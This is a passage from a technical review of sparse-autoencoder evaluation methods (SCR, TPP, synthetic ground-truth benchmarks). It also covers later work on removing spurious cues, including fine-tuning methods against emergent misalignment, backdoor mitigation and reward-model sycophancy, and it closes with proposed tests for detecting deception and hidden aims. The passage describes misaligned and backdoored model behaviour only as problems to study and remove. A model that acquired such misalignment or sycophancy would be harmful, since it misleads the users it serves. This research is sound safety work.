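TPP is less reliable. For N up to 20, its standard deviation on the main Gemma SAE is between 16% and 39% of the score. At N = 10 and N = 20, the smallest reliable difference exceeds the score, so someone running TPP once on this SAE and once on a useless one could not tell them apart. The relative noise is high partly because the scores are low. A Matryoshka SAE at a later layer of the same model scored 0.218 at N = 20, and the same amount of noise would matter much less there. On GPT-2 Small, the standard deviation at N = 20 is only 3.5% of the score.

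### Different designs and near-identical ones

Noise matters only relative to the differences an evaluation is meant to detect, so Chanin trained four SAEs on Gemma-2-2B that should be easy to tell apart: two BatchTopK and two Matryoshka, with 50 or 100 latents active on average. For each evaluation, he divided the spread between the four SAEs' average scores by the jitter between checkpoints of the same SAE.

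SCR does well on this measure for N up to 20, with a ratio of 3.5 to 3.9. The ratio is 2.8 to 4.2 for sparse probing, 2.6 for RAVEL's disentanglement score and 1.8 for automated interpretability. Only the reconstruction measures and sae-probes, a version of sparse probing with 113 datasets instead of five, are clearly better. Above N = 20, SCR's ratio drops to 1.5.

He also tried a harder comparison of four versions of one Matryoshka design that differ only in how many nested dictionary sizes they use at each training step. He trained each version from three seeds and split the variance in scores into differences between versions, between seeds of the same version, and between checkpoints.

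| Evaluation | Between versions | Between training seeds | Between checkpoints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction error | 39% | 0% | 61% |
| sae-probes, one latent | 27% | 8% | 65% |
| SCR, N = 10 | 9% | 45% | 46% |
| SCR, N = 20 | 15% | 68% | 17% |
| TPP, N = 10 | 10% | 13% | 77% |

In simulations with pure noise, the share between versions exceeded 10% about one time in 50 and exceeded 20% less than one time in 1,000. SCR therefore gives weak evidence of a difference between the versions at N = 20 and hardly any at N = 10. At N = 10, each of the three training seeds produced a different winner, but Chanin notes that this would happen 38% of the time if winners were picked at random.

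This experiment cannot show whether SCR missed a real difference in quality, because nobody knows whether the four versions differ in quality. The large share for training seeds does suggest that retraining an SAE changes its SCR score substantially. That change may reflect real differences in the features, since Chanin cites work in which only about 30% of features recurred when researchers retrained the same SAE with another seed. A paper that compares two similar designs using one SAE of each is therefore likely to report a difference that comes from the seeds rather than the designs.

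### Scores during training

As a sanity check in 2024, Karvonen and colleagues tested whether SCR scores improve as an SAE trains, and SCR passed. It failed the same check when Chanin trained his four different SAEs for 1.5 billion tokens, 7.5 times as long. He fitted a straight line to each SAE's scores after the first 100 million tokens. The table gives the slopes for the BatchTopK SAEs, in points of SCR score per billion tokens.

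| SAE | N = 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 | 100 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK, 50 active | −0.028 | −0.065 | −0.065 | −0.077 | −0.083 | −0.038 |
| BatchTopK, 100 active | −0.030 | −0.033 | −0.070 | −0.066 | −0.103 | −0.060 |

Over the remaining 1.4 billion tokens, these slopes add up to falls of 0.09 and 0.05 at N = 10 and 0.09 and 0.10 at N = 20. All four falls are larger than the smallest reliable difference. Neither Matryoshka SAE declined at N = 10, but both did at N = 50 or more. TPP improved for all four SAEs at N = 10 or less and declined for all four at N = 50 or more.

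The two studies conflict less than they seem to. In the 2024 experiment, SAEs reached 85% of their final SCR score in the first 20 million of 200 million tokens, before the period that Chanin's slopes cover. The studies overlap only between 100 and 200 million tokens, where Chanin's steepest slope for N = 10 predicts a fall of less than 0.007, too little to notice. Karvonen and colleagues followed SAEs up to 500 million tokens for *SAEBench* and found that most of the improvement on many measures came in the first 50 million. Even over that longer period, Chanin's slope predicts a fall of only about 0.026. So SCR probably rises steeply at first, levels off, and then, for some designs, slowly declines.

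Chanin's slopes show that a BatchTopK SAE scores lower after 1.5 billion tokens of training than after 100 million. He writes that this decline implies an untrained SAE is better than a trained one, but the slopes do not show that, because he left out the untrained checkpoint and the first 100 million tokens.

The worsening SCR score could even be correct, since training encourages absorption and a long run might leave an SAE with less cleanly separated gender latents. But sae-probes, automated interpretability and RAVEL's disentanglement score all rose throughout training, and RAVEL also tests whether an SAE separates related attributes. Chanin did not measure absorption, which he considers a diagnosis of one specific fault and not a general measure of quality. We do not know how good the SAEs were at each checkpoint, so we cannot tell whether the SCR score was wrong or reflected a real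 deterioration.

### A synthetic model with known features

The way around this problem is to build data from features one has chosen. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, do this with 16,384 feature directions in a space of 768 dimensions. They generate each activation by choosing which features fire, giving each a strength, and adding up the directions:

$$x = \sum_{i=1}^{16384} c_i f_i + b$$

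Here $f_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, $c_i$ is its strength (zero if it does not fire), and $b$ is a constant vector. About 34 features fire at a time. The most common features fire on up to 40% of activations and the rarest on about 0.05%.

Some of the structure imitates language. Two thirds of the features form 128 trees, in which a feature can fire only if its parent does, just as "dog" requires "animal". Features with the same parent exclude each other, as "dog" excludes "bird". The SAEs have only 4,096 latents, so they cannot learn every feature. The same is probably true of SAEs on real language models.

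Because the features are known, there are two direct measures of an SAE's quality. GT-MCC (mean correlation coefficient against the ground truth) asks whether the SAE has learned the right directions. It pairs each latent with a different feature so that the pairs match as closely as possible overall, then averages the absolute cosine similarity between decoder direction and feature direction:

$$\text{GT-MCC} = \frac{1}{4096}\sum_{(j,i)\,\in\,\text{pairs}} |d_j \cdot f_i|$$

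GT-F1 measures how well each latent detects its best-matching feature. It combines precision, the share of the latent's firings on which the feature is present, and recall, the share of the feature's occurrences on which the latent fires.

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

A latent that fires on 90 of a feature's 100 occurrences, but also fires 30 times when the feature is absent, has a precision of 0.75, a recall of 0.9 and an F1 of 0.82. The final score is the average over latents.

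GT-F1 and GT-MCC can disagree. An SAE with too many active latents may have good directions but many false positives, which lower GT-F1 but barely change GT-MCC. Chanin accepts an evaluation as valid if it tracks either measure.

The best SAE, a Matryoshka SAE, reached a GT-F1 of about 0.88, while logistic regression probes trained with the true labels averaged 0.97. Matryoshka SAEs had the best scores on both quality measures despite reconstructing poorly, and the same pattern appears in SCR scores on Gemma-2-2B. This is some independent support for SCR's best-known result, although a synthetic model full of hierarchies is bound to suit an SAE designed for them.

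Chanin and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge that nobody knows how many features a real model has or how strongly they correlate, so the settings are partly guesses. They also assume that every feature is a single direction.

### What SCR measured on the synthetic SAEs

For the audit, Chanin trained 35 SAEs on this data, covering five designs and seven levels of L0. He added a perfect SAE, whose decoder directions are the first 4,096 true features and whose latents have exactly the right activations. He also built a synthetic version of SCR, in which the presence of one feature, or of either of two features, represents profession and another feature represents gender. The profession and gender features always come from different trees so that they can occur together.

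The table gives Spearman correlations between evaluation scores and true quality across the 35 trained SAEs. A value of 1 means the evaluation ranks the SAEs in the right order, and −1 means it ranks them in reverse.

| Evaluation | With GT-MCC | With GT-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| SCR, N = 10 | +0.65 | +0.41 |
| SCR, N = 100 | −0.15 | −0.34 |
| SCR, N = 500 | −0.64 | −0.42 |
| TPP, N = 10 | −0.03 | −0.69 |
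| TPP, N = 500 | +0.60 | −0.49 |
| Sparse probing, single features, 1 latent | +0.70 | +0.31 |
| Sparse probing, single features, 16 latents | +0.49 | −0.22 |

At N = 10, SCR tracks GT-MCC about as well as sparse probing does on the simplest tasks. Sparse probing tracks it more closely on combinations of features, where the correlation reaches +0.87. At N = 500, SCR tends to score worse SAEs higher. Chanin reports a correlation of −0.31 at N = 50, but this is only borderline evidence of a reversal, because with 35 SAEs the standard error of a rank correlation is about 0.17 if there is no true relationship.

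The results for large N may also be less relevant to real SAEs than they look. Removing 500 latents eliminates 12% of a dictionary of 4,096, but less than 1% of the larger Gemma Scope SAE.

A more serious failure occurred at N = 10, where 11 of the 35 trained SAEs scored higher than the perfect one. Improving an SAE beyond a certain point may therefore lower its score.

### Why a perfect SAE can score badly

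Chanin does not explain this failure, but the way SCR works suggests two reasons. Both are inferences that no one seems to have tested.

One possible reason the correlation turns negative as N grows is that N is the same for every SAE. A perfect SAE with a single latent for the spurious attribute loses nine others at N = 10. Some of these will represent related features, such as the spurious feature's parent, and removing them may help. After those, the ranking continues with latents that are associated with the spurious attribute only by chance. A latent for the intended attribute is likely to be removed at large N, because it fires often, and even a small chance difference can rank it above thousands of latents that hardly ever fire. An SAE that spreads the spurious attribute over many latents loses fewer unrelated ones.

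It explains the result at N = 10 less well, since nine extra latents out of 4,096 may do little harm. There, setting latents to zero could be the problem. In the earlier three-latent example, removing the "she" latent completely pushed every output below the threshold, so the SAE would score 0. Now suppose that a worse SAE splits "she" over so many latents that the test removes only half of its effect:

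| Biography | Before | Cue fully removed | Cue half removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Female nurse | 1.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| Male nurse | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Female professor | 0.5 | −1.5 | −0.5 |
| Male professor | −1.5 | −1.5 | −1.5 |

A positive output means "nurse". With the gender cue half removed, the probe gets three of the four professions right, and the worse SAE scores 0.5. It scores higher than the better SAE because it leaves enough of the cue to keep the female nurse above a threshold that the probe learned with gender included.

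The synthetic data are especially prone to this problem because a synthetic feature either fires or doesn't, so there is no latent for "he" to offset the shift.

Both explanations would be easy to check by testing the perfect SAE at N = 1, or by setting the chosen latents to their averages instead of zero. If the perfect SAE then scored highest, the problem would be the ablation, and SCR might be fixable.

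### How stable the correlation is

The biased probe's mixture of cues depends on its training, so Chanin varied the batch size and recomputed the correlation at N = 10. He used one set of synthetic tasks and 39 SAEs, including the perfect one and three he had deliberately damaged.

| Batch size | With GT-MCC | With GT-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | +0.72 | +0.65 |
| 16 (the default) | +0.79 | +0.70 |
| 32 | +0.70 | +0.61 |
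| 64 | +0.54 | +0.49 |

The default batch size works best, and only a batch size of 64 does much worse. The choice of tasks matters about as much as the batch size. At the default batch size, the correlation with GT-MCC averages +0.64 over three sets of tasks, so the other two sets must average about +0.57. Each set has only 9 to 12 pairs of features, though the real benchmark has just eight.

Chanin puts more weight on another experiment, in which he changed the synthetic model. Among the trained SAEs, SCR's correlation with GT-MCC was +0.90 when feature strengths varied more, +0.30 when features fired half as often, and −0.10 when they fired 1.5 times as often. He argues that sampling noise cannot explain differences this large, and cites them as a reason to avoid SCR.

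But each of these correlations comes from only five SAEs. With five items, the standard error of a rank correlation is 0.5 when there is no true relationship, and swapping two neighbours in the ranking changes the correlation by 0.1. A true correlation of 0.65 in every version of the model could plausibly produce both +0.90 and −0.10. Chanin acknowledges, when discussing limitations, that the variation combines real differences with noise from a single set of tasks. When he includes the damaged and perfect SAEs, bringing the total to nine, the correlations range from +0.13 to +0.64.

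He also judges sparse probing more leniently. Its correlation was 0.00 in the model with less frequent firing, which he attributes to an irregular relationship between L0 and GT-MCC in that model rather than a fault in the evaluation. He may be right, but a panel of five SAEs could just as easily give a misleading result for SCR.

TPP also correlates more strongly with GT-MCC in these variants than in the main model. Over the nine SAEs, the correlation at N = 10 was between +0.65 and +0.77, compared with +0.18 in the main model with the same kinds of damaged and perfect SAEs included. Part of that correlation comes from ranking random SAEs at the bottom, which is easy. Still, the results suggest that Chanin's estimate of roughly zero for TPP is specific to one synthetic model.

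### Telling broken SAEs from working ones

SCR does best on a more basic test, which compares the smaller Gemma Scope SAE with its shuffled-decoder and random versions. The scores below are averages over three runs.

| Evaluation | Original SAE | Shuffled decoder | Random weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing | 0.858 | 0.857 | 0.744 |
| sae-probes | 0.881 | 0.881 | 0.745 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.790 | 0.790 | 0.694 |
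| RAVEL, disentanglement | 0.697 | 0.290 | 0.291 |
| SCR, N = 10 | 0.208 | −0.002 | −0.002 |
| TPP, N = 10 | 0.046 | 0.004 | 0.002 |

Sparse probing, sae-probes and automated interpretability use only the latents' activations, so shuffling the SAE doesn't lower its scores on them, even though editing a model with that SAE would change the wrong things. The random SAE still scores about 0.74 on both kinds of probing, which someone could mistake for modest success. Both broken SAEs score about zero on SCR.

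This matters because Chanin recommends sae-probes as the most reliable evaluation in the suite. Its scores have little noise and improve with training, but a researcher who relied on it alone would have no evidence that the decoder works. RAVEL provides that evidence with much less noise than SCR. However, its datasets in *SAEBench* are specific to Gemma-2-2B, and it takes about 45 minutes per SAE, compared with six for SCR. Chanin also could not check RAVEL against true quality, because it needs real text.

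### Whether to follow the advice

The case for dropping TPP is strong. At small N it is too noisy to be useful on the SAE that Chanin tested most, and at large N its score falls during training. Its correlation with GT-F1 is negative throughout the main synthetic test.

Chanin judges SCR mainly at N = 10, but later papers such as *Data Whitening Improves Sparse Autoencoder Learning* (2025) and *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training* (2025) follow *SAEBench* in using N = 20. Using N = 20 does not fix SCR, because the scores of the BatchTopK SAEs decline during training there too. The noise is about the same at both settings. The correlation with GT-MCC is still positive at N = 20, though that result comes from a single set of tasks and only 15 SAEs.

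At these settings, SCR detects broken decoders, separates very different designs better than automated interpretability does, and tracks GT-MCC moderately well. It also ranks a perfect SAE below 11 imperfect ones, and it falls during long training for one common design. Researchers can use SCR to identify a bad SAE, or as evidence of a large difference between designs when other measures also show that difference. They should not use it to choose between two good SAEs, which is what most papers on new training methods need a benchmark for.

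Chanin co-wrote *SAEBench* with 14 others, and he also co-wrote the synthetic benchmark that supplies the ground truth. None of his *SAEBench* co-authors appears to have published a reply, and nobody seems to have replicated the audit. The audit's training results come from one language model, with one run for each of the four main SAEs. Chanin has released the code and the SAEs, so other researchers could rerun the test on the perfect SAE with averages instead of zeros, without training anything new.

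## Harder tasks than gender and profession

Since 2025, researchers have tried to remove cues such as the background of a photograph or a preference for flattery. Unlike gender in the biographies, these cues can't be captured by a list of words. Most of the researchers wanted to improve a model rather than evaluate SAEs, so few of their experiments would work as tests of SAEs without changes.

### Blocking a concept during fine-tuning

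SHIFT retrains only a linear probe after the ablation. Casademunt, Juang and colleagues extended the idea to a whole language model in *Steering Out-of-Distribution Generalization with Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning* (2025). Their method, CAFT, finds directions that represent an unwanted concept, using either SAE latents or principal components, and projects them out of the activations while the model trains. Iterative nullspace projection does the same with the direction of a gender classifier. CAFT's projection also applies to the gradients, so training cannot use those directions. It removes more than zeroing a latent does, because it removes everything along the direction even when the latent is inactive.

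Casademunt and colleagues tried CAFT on multiple-choice questions with spurious cues and on emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on a narrow kind of bad example, such as insecure code, starts giving harmful answers to unrelated questions. *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues, 2026) treats emergent misalignment as a spurious correlation. Every training example contains insecure code and also conveys the attitude of someone hiding a flaw on purpose, so the model learns both. The paper cites an earlier experiment in which the same code, presented as teaching material, did not make the model misaligned.

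Later results for CAFT are mixed. *Inoculation Adapters* (Riché, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tests it in nine setups whose training data show one trait the model should learn and one it should not. In one, the data are harmful advice about extreme sports, written in French, and the model should learn to answer in French without becoming harmful. Both traits can spread to new prompts, so a method that hinders the learning of both gains nothing. On average, CAFT did worse than the best methods, which attach a temporary module that already has the unwanted trait, so that training pushes the model less towards learning it. The confidence intervals are wide, however, and the comparison is no evidence about SAE latents, because this version of CAFT removed five principal components instead. *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026) reports that CAFT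 substantially reduced backdoors (bad behaviour set off by a hidden trigger) in several model families.

Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, give more direct evidence about SAEs. They compared Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with a copy fine-tuned on bad financial advice and chose latents automatically in three steps:

1. Find the latents whose average activation changed most on 44 general prompts.
2. Keep those that cause misalignment when added to the original model and reduce it when subtracted from the misaligned one.
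3. Rank these by the largest effect they can have before too many answers become incoherent.

This left 20 latents. Ustaomeroglu and Qu then fine-tuned the original model with an extra penalty on them:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{block}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k \in K^{+}} \mathrm{ReLU}\big(z_k - z_k^{\text{base}}\big)^2 + \sum_{k \in K^{-}} \mathrm{ReLU}\big(z_k^{\text{base}} - z_k\big)^2\right]$$

Here $z_k^{\text{base}}$ is the activation of latent $k$ in the original model, $K^{+}$ contains the latents that rise with misalignment, and $K^{-}$ contains those that fall. There is no penalty for leaving the latents at their original activations, but there is one for raising those in $K^{+}$ or lowering those in $K^{-}$.

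Ordinary fine-tuning on bad financial advice made 40% of answers to unrelated prompts misaligned. A moderate penalty cut this to 21% with hardly any incoherence, and a very strong one cut it to 2.8% but made 12% of answers incoherent. Penalizing the same 20 latents also worked for other kinds of bad training data. Over six domains, misalignment fell by 93% on average, incoherent answers rose by 2.7 percentage points, and performance on the training task fell by 4.1% in relative terms. This trade-off was better than those of the four rival methods, which included steering and a penalty for departing from the original model's outputs. Penalizing random latents had little effect, and penalizing the latents from the first step alone had only part of the effect, so the causal check matters.

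When training continued for more epochs, misalignment gradually returned. Ustaomeroglu and Qu repeated the selection on the resulting model and found more latents in the same layer that could control misalignment. Blocking both sets gave consistently lower misalignment. The original 20 latents had probably covered only part of the concept.

The relapse suggests that one could compare SAEs by how many latents one must block to prevent it. Long training recovers whatever remains of the concept, much as retraining the probe does in SHIFT. The test would take a lot of compute, because each SAE needs several fine-tuning runs. It also requires a misaligned model to select the latents from, so someone has to know what has gone wrong.

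Gilligan-Lee and colleagues need neither an SAE nor a name for the cue. They fine-tune the model once in the ordinary way and take the leading singular vectors $u$ and $v$ of the change in each weight matrix, which give the single pattern that contributes most to that change. They then start again from the original model and remove this pattern from every gradient $g$:

$$g \leftarrow g - \langle g,\, uv^{\top} \rangle\, uv^{\top}$$

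This method eliminated misalignment from insecure code while keeping 98% of the performance on the coding task, and cut misalignment from bad medical advice about fivefold. In a third experiment, financial advice from right-leaning Reddit posts had shifted a model's politics, and the method more than halved the shift. The method depends on the cue being one consistent pattern that dominates the weight change, so it might not work for a more varied cue. SAE methods should still have to beat it as a baseline on emergent misalignment.

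They also object to removing a concept altogether, as CAFT does, because the model may have good uses for it. They would instead prevent only new reliance on it. The one-sided penalty in *BLOCK-EM* largely avoids this problem, but zeroing a latent in SHIFT or SCR does not.

### Backgrounds and hair colour in photographs

Waterbirds, a standard image counterpart to the biographies, combines photographs of birds with land or water backgrounds. The classifier has to tell waterbirds from landbirds, and the background is the spurious cue. CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, allows similar tests with hair colour and gender.

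Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, ran both on CLIP, a model that matches images with captions. They selected latents that fire more strongly on average when the cue is present, and used labelled validation images to decide how large the difference had to be. As a control, they did the same with ordinary neurons. The table gives worst-group accuracy, in percent, at each method's best layer.

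| Method | CelebA | Waterbirds |
|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 77.8 | 22.4 |
| Neurons set to zero | 78.9 | 22.4 |
| SAE latents set to zero | 81.1 | 24.6 |
| SAE latents, allowing losses of up to 4% in other groups | 86.7 | 36.6 |

The gains under the stricter rule are tiny. All the worst-group figures for CelebA are multiples of 1/180, so the group probably has 180 images, and the gain from 77.8% to 81.1% is probably six more images classified correctly. The 81.1% is also the best result from 12 layers and several SAEs. The 14-point gain on Waterbirds under the looser rule is more convincing, but nearly two thirds of the worst group is still misclassified.

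Joseph and colleagues did better against typographic attacks, in which someone writes a word such as "tiger" on a picture to mislead CLIP. Zeroing 495 of 49,152 latents raised accuracy from 0.54 to 0.79 on one set of attacked images, from 0.66 to 0.72 on another and from 0.63 to 0.67 on a third. It lowered accuracy on ordinary images by 0.7 points. A defence that requires training reached 0.83, 0.73 and 0.66 on the attacked sets. Typographic attacks would make a good test of SAEs, because anyone can add a word to an image and know exactly what should not affect the classification.

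Methods without SAEs also do well on Waterbirds. *Quantifying Structure in CLIP Embeddings* (2025) uses matrix decomposition to split CLIP's output into 50 concepts, removes those related to the background, and reports a 22.6% improvement in worst-group accuracy. The two experiments may use different classifiers, so the gains are not strictly comparable, but they don't suggest that Waterbirds needs an SAE.

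*"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (2026) uses cross-layer transcoders, which are related to SAEs and reproduce the computation between layers. It automatically selects units that belong to the model's circuit for water or for land, but not both, and sets them to their average value instead of zero. This worked better in the worst group than an earlier method that relied on a person to remove concepts such as "bamboo" and "forest". Using the average should also avoid the shifted threshold that can distort SCR scores.

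SCR has not transferred easily to images. *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity* (2026) tried it on Waterbirds with three other vision models and dropped it because the classifiers did not learn the background cue.

### Formatting, length and flattery in reward models

A reward model scores a language model's answers, and developers use the scores to train the language model. If the reward model gives extra points for length or flattery, the language model learns to be long-winded or flattering. Removing such a preference from the reward model is close to the problem that motivated SHIFT.

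In *SteerRM*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) tried to remove reward models' preference for Markdown formatting, such as bold text and lists. They generated 500 pairs of answers with the same wording, one formatted and one plain, and looked for latents that fired consistently and much more strongly on the formatted version. They set the top ten latents to zero in six reward models built on Llama-3.1-8B.

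Their benchmark asks a reward model to choose between a correct and an incorrect answer. Compared with the incorrect answer, the correct answer has better formatting in the Easy part, the same formatting in the Normal part, and worse formatting in the Hard part. The percentages below are averages over the six models, calculated from the paper's results.

| Method | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
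| Original reward model | 88.1 | 74.2 | 46.2 |
| Ten SAE latents set to zero | 83.0 | 73.1 | 53.5 |
| Average difference subtracted | 41.7 | 52.1 | 60.8 |

If the three parts differed only in formatting, an unbiased model would score the same on all of them. Zeroing ten latents reduces the gap between Easy and Hard from 41.9 points to 29.5, leaving about 70% of it. The Normal score falls by only a point, so the edit does little damage. The benchmark is one of the better candidates for a new test because it separately measures how much of the cue an SAE's latents capture and how much other information they carry, whereas SCR combines the two in one number.

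Sun and colleagues conclude that this kind of correction requires decomposition with an SAE, because subtracting the average difference between formatted and plain answers ruined the reward models. But that subtraction is a poor baseline because it removes the same vector from every answer, formatted or not. If a linear head were applied directly to the result, every score would change by the same amount and the rankings would stay the same. The subtraction affects the rankings only through the nonlinear layers that follow, and in two of the models it produced a strong preference for plain text.

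A fairer baseline removes each answer's own component along the direction, as CAFT does. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) did this without SAEs for other biases in five reward models. They reduced biases related to length, expressions of uncertainty and answer position, with no significant loss of accuracy on a general benchmark.

Formatting cues can also be deleted from the text. Many of the latents that Sun and colleagues found fire on symbols such as the asterisks around bold words, and stripping the Markdown from both answers before scoring would remove all of those symbols. They also tested a second cue, politeness. Adding polite phrases to the worse answers lowered one model's accuracy from 65.5% to 61.0%, and zeroing latents raised it to 66.0%.

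Sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user, is a harder case. Fein and colleagues found that it was hard to remove along a single direction, as was a preference for the writing style of particular language models. An SAE might work better if it splits sycophancy into several latents that can be removed together.

Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *BiasReducer*, made some progress on sycophancy, though not with an ordinary SAE. They trained a similar network in which labels and rewritten answers force particular latents to track named attributes, including length, confidence and sycophancy. For each attribute $a$, they computed the covariance $C_a$ between the reward model's activations and the latent, and reduced the reward head's weights $w$ along it:

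$$w' = w - \lambda\,\frac{w \cdot C_a}{C_a \cdot C_a}\,C_a$$

The constant $\lambda$ sets the strength of the edit. Combining several such edits raised accuracy by 8.3, 18.0 and 6.9 points on three benchmarks of reward-model bias. For each new dataset, the method selects which attributes to correct without using data on which answers people preferred, so nobody has to specify the cue as long as it is on the list of attributes.

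The improvement carried over to language models trained with the edited scores. In Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, training with the original reward model raised a sycophancy score from 0.06 to 0.11, while training with the edited one lowered it to 0.03. Another language model, Claude Sonnet 5, rated the quality of the answers about the same in both cases.

SAEs did poorly in Liu and colleagues' comparisons. When they trained an ordinary SAE on the same data and took the best-matching latent for each attribute, the average correlation with the attribute was 0.26, compared with 0.55 with their labels. Editing along a latent's decoder direction instead of $C_a$ gained about half a point on each benchmark, while the single best edit along $C_a$ gained 6 to 16 points. The second result could be worrying because SCR also removes latents along their decoder directions, but Liu and colleagues' network is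 a poor guide to the SAEs in *SAEBench*. It keeps half of its latents active on every input and learns from differences between pairs of answers.

Removing one bias can also strengthen another. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) warns that correcting for length is most likely to push a language model towards sycophancy and expressions of confidence, because reward models rely on several correlated cues. A test of SAEs on reward models should therefore measure several biases after each ablation, as TPP measures side effects on other classes.

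### Automatic judges for unknown cues

Nearly all of these methods choose latents using labels, paired examples or a second model that already shows the problem. SHIFT needs only someone who knows what the classifier is for. Mu and Chen (2026) come closest to this in *Making Clinical Language Models Auditable*. They predict from hospital discharge notes whether a patient will die within 30 days, and want the classifier to ignore templates, separators and boilerplate. They use a language model to label each latent as clinically relevant or an artefact, based on the passages that activate it most strongly. They then subtract all the artefact latents, keep the SAE's reconstruction error, and train the later layers on the result.

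They report better predictions than the same models make with ordinary fine-tuning. They also compare against a classifier trained on notes with the artefacts deleted, the equivalent of deleting "she" from the biographies. But the test notes come from the same collection as the training notes and contain the same templates. A classifier could improve on them for other reasons, such as having less noise to fit, so accuracy alone does not show that it has stopped using artefacts. A test of SAEs would need notes from a hospital with different templates, or a set in which templates and outcomes are unrelated.

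*From Weights to Concepts* (2026) applies a similar judge to CLIP without an SAE. It describes 4,096 singular vectors of the model's weights in words, has GPT-5-mini rate from 1 to 5 how strongly each relates to backgrounds or locations, and removes those rated 3 or more. This judge is given the cue, so its task is easier than the one Mu and Chen set. SCR does not test whether SAE latents or singular vectors are easier to sort correctly, but running the same judge on both would.

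### Image pairs that differ in one attribute

Another way to get a known answer is to change one thing in the input and see which latents respond. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues built two sets of synthetic image pairs for this purpose, synCUB and synCOCO, in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026). In one pair, a bird's belly changes from solid to striped and everything else is meant to stay the same.

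The procedure first matches latents to attributes that people have labelled in images. For "striped belly", it picks the latent whose firing best matches the label, then adds latents that cover the images the first one missed, and stops when the match no longer improves. This allows for feature splitting, where several latents jointly represent one attribute.

The image pairs then test the match. Let $z_i$ be 1 if latent $i$ fires on the original image and 0 if not, let $z'_i$ be the same for the changed image, and let $I$ be the set of latents matched to the added attribute. The response is

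$$\delta_{\text{add}} = \max_{i \in I} z'_i - \max_{i \in I} z_i$$

A set's response is 1 if the set switches on, 0 if nothing changes and −1 if it switches off. When the attribute "solid belly" is removed, the response of its set should be −1. Klotz and colleagues combine the average responses into the TAPAScore.

They report that, of the metrics they evaluated, only the matching score and TAPAScore reliably distinguished trained SAEs from untrained ones. Larger dictionaries matched the labels better but tended to respond less accurately to the changes, so medium-sized SAEs did best overall. SCR scores on Gemma-2-2B also fell as most SAE designs grew wider. Because the two results agree, the decline in SCR scores is less likely to come only from removing a fixed number of latents.

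TAPAScore depends only on which latents fire. It would therefore miss the shuffled decoder that SCR detected in Chanin's audit. But the same pairs could test removal too. If $x_A$ and $x_B$ are the activations for the two images, and $x'_A$ and $x'_B$ are the activations after zeroing the matched latents, then

$$\frac{\lVert x'_A - x'_B \rVert}{\lVert x_A - x_B \rVert}$$

should be close to zero. This needs no biased probe, so the batch size and the position of a threshold could not affect the result. One would still have to check that the ablation leaves other attributes alone, since deleting everything would also bring the ratio to zero. The formatted and plain answers in *SteerRM* would allow the same test on text.

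### Proposals for safety-relevant tests

The 2025 LessWrong critique that matched SHIFT by deleting gendered words also suggested harder tasks. Its author argued that researchers had focused on how well a method separates two concepts and had paid too little attention to which concepts are worth separating. The pair that matters for safety is doing what a person wants and doing what looks good to them, which is very different from gender and profession.

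One suggestion was to use SHIFT to improve a probe that detects deception from a model's activations. According to the critique, success would be conclusive evidence, because deception does not depend on particular words. Nobody seems to have published an attempt.

The original proposal was to make reward models less sycophantic by finding the SAE latents that most affect their scores, judging which are irrelevant, and removing those. Researchers have partly tried this. Sun and colleagues used ordinary SAE latents but removed formatting and politeness rather than sycophancy, while Liu and colleagues addressed sycophancy but used labels to shape the latents.

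The hardest task suggested was to distinguish models that behave alike in training but have different aims. *BLOCK-EM* comes closest, since its latents distinguish a misaligned model from a normal one. But Ustaomeroglu and Qu found those latents using prompts on which the two models already behave differently, and the proposed task excludes such prompts.

The insecure-code experiments could supply a harder task with a known answer. Researchers would fine-tune one model on code with deliberately hidden flaws and another on the same code presented as teaching material. Both would write insecure code when asked, but only the first would be misaligned elsewhere. A judge would then have to identify the misaligned model using only the latents active while the models write code.
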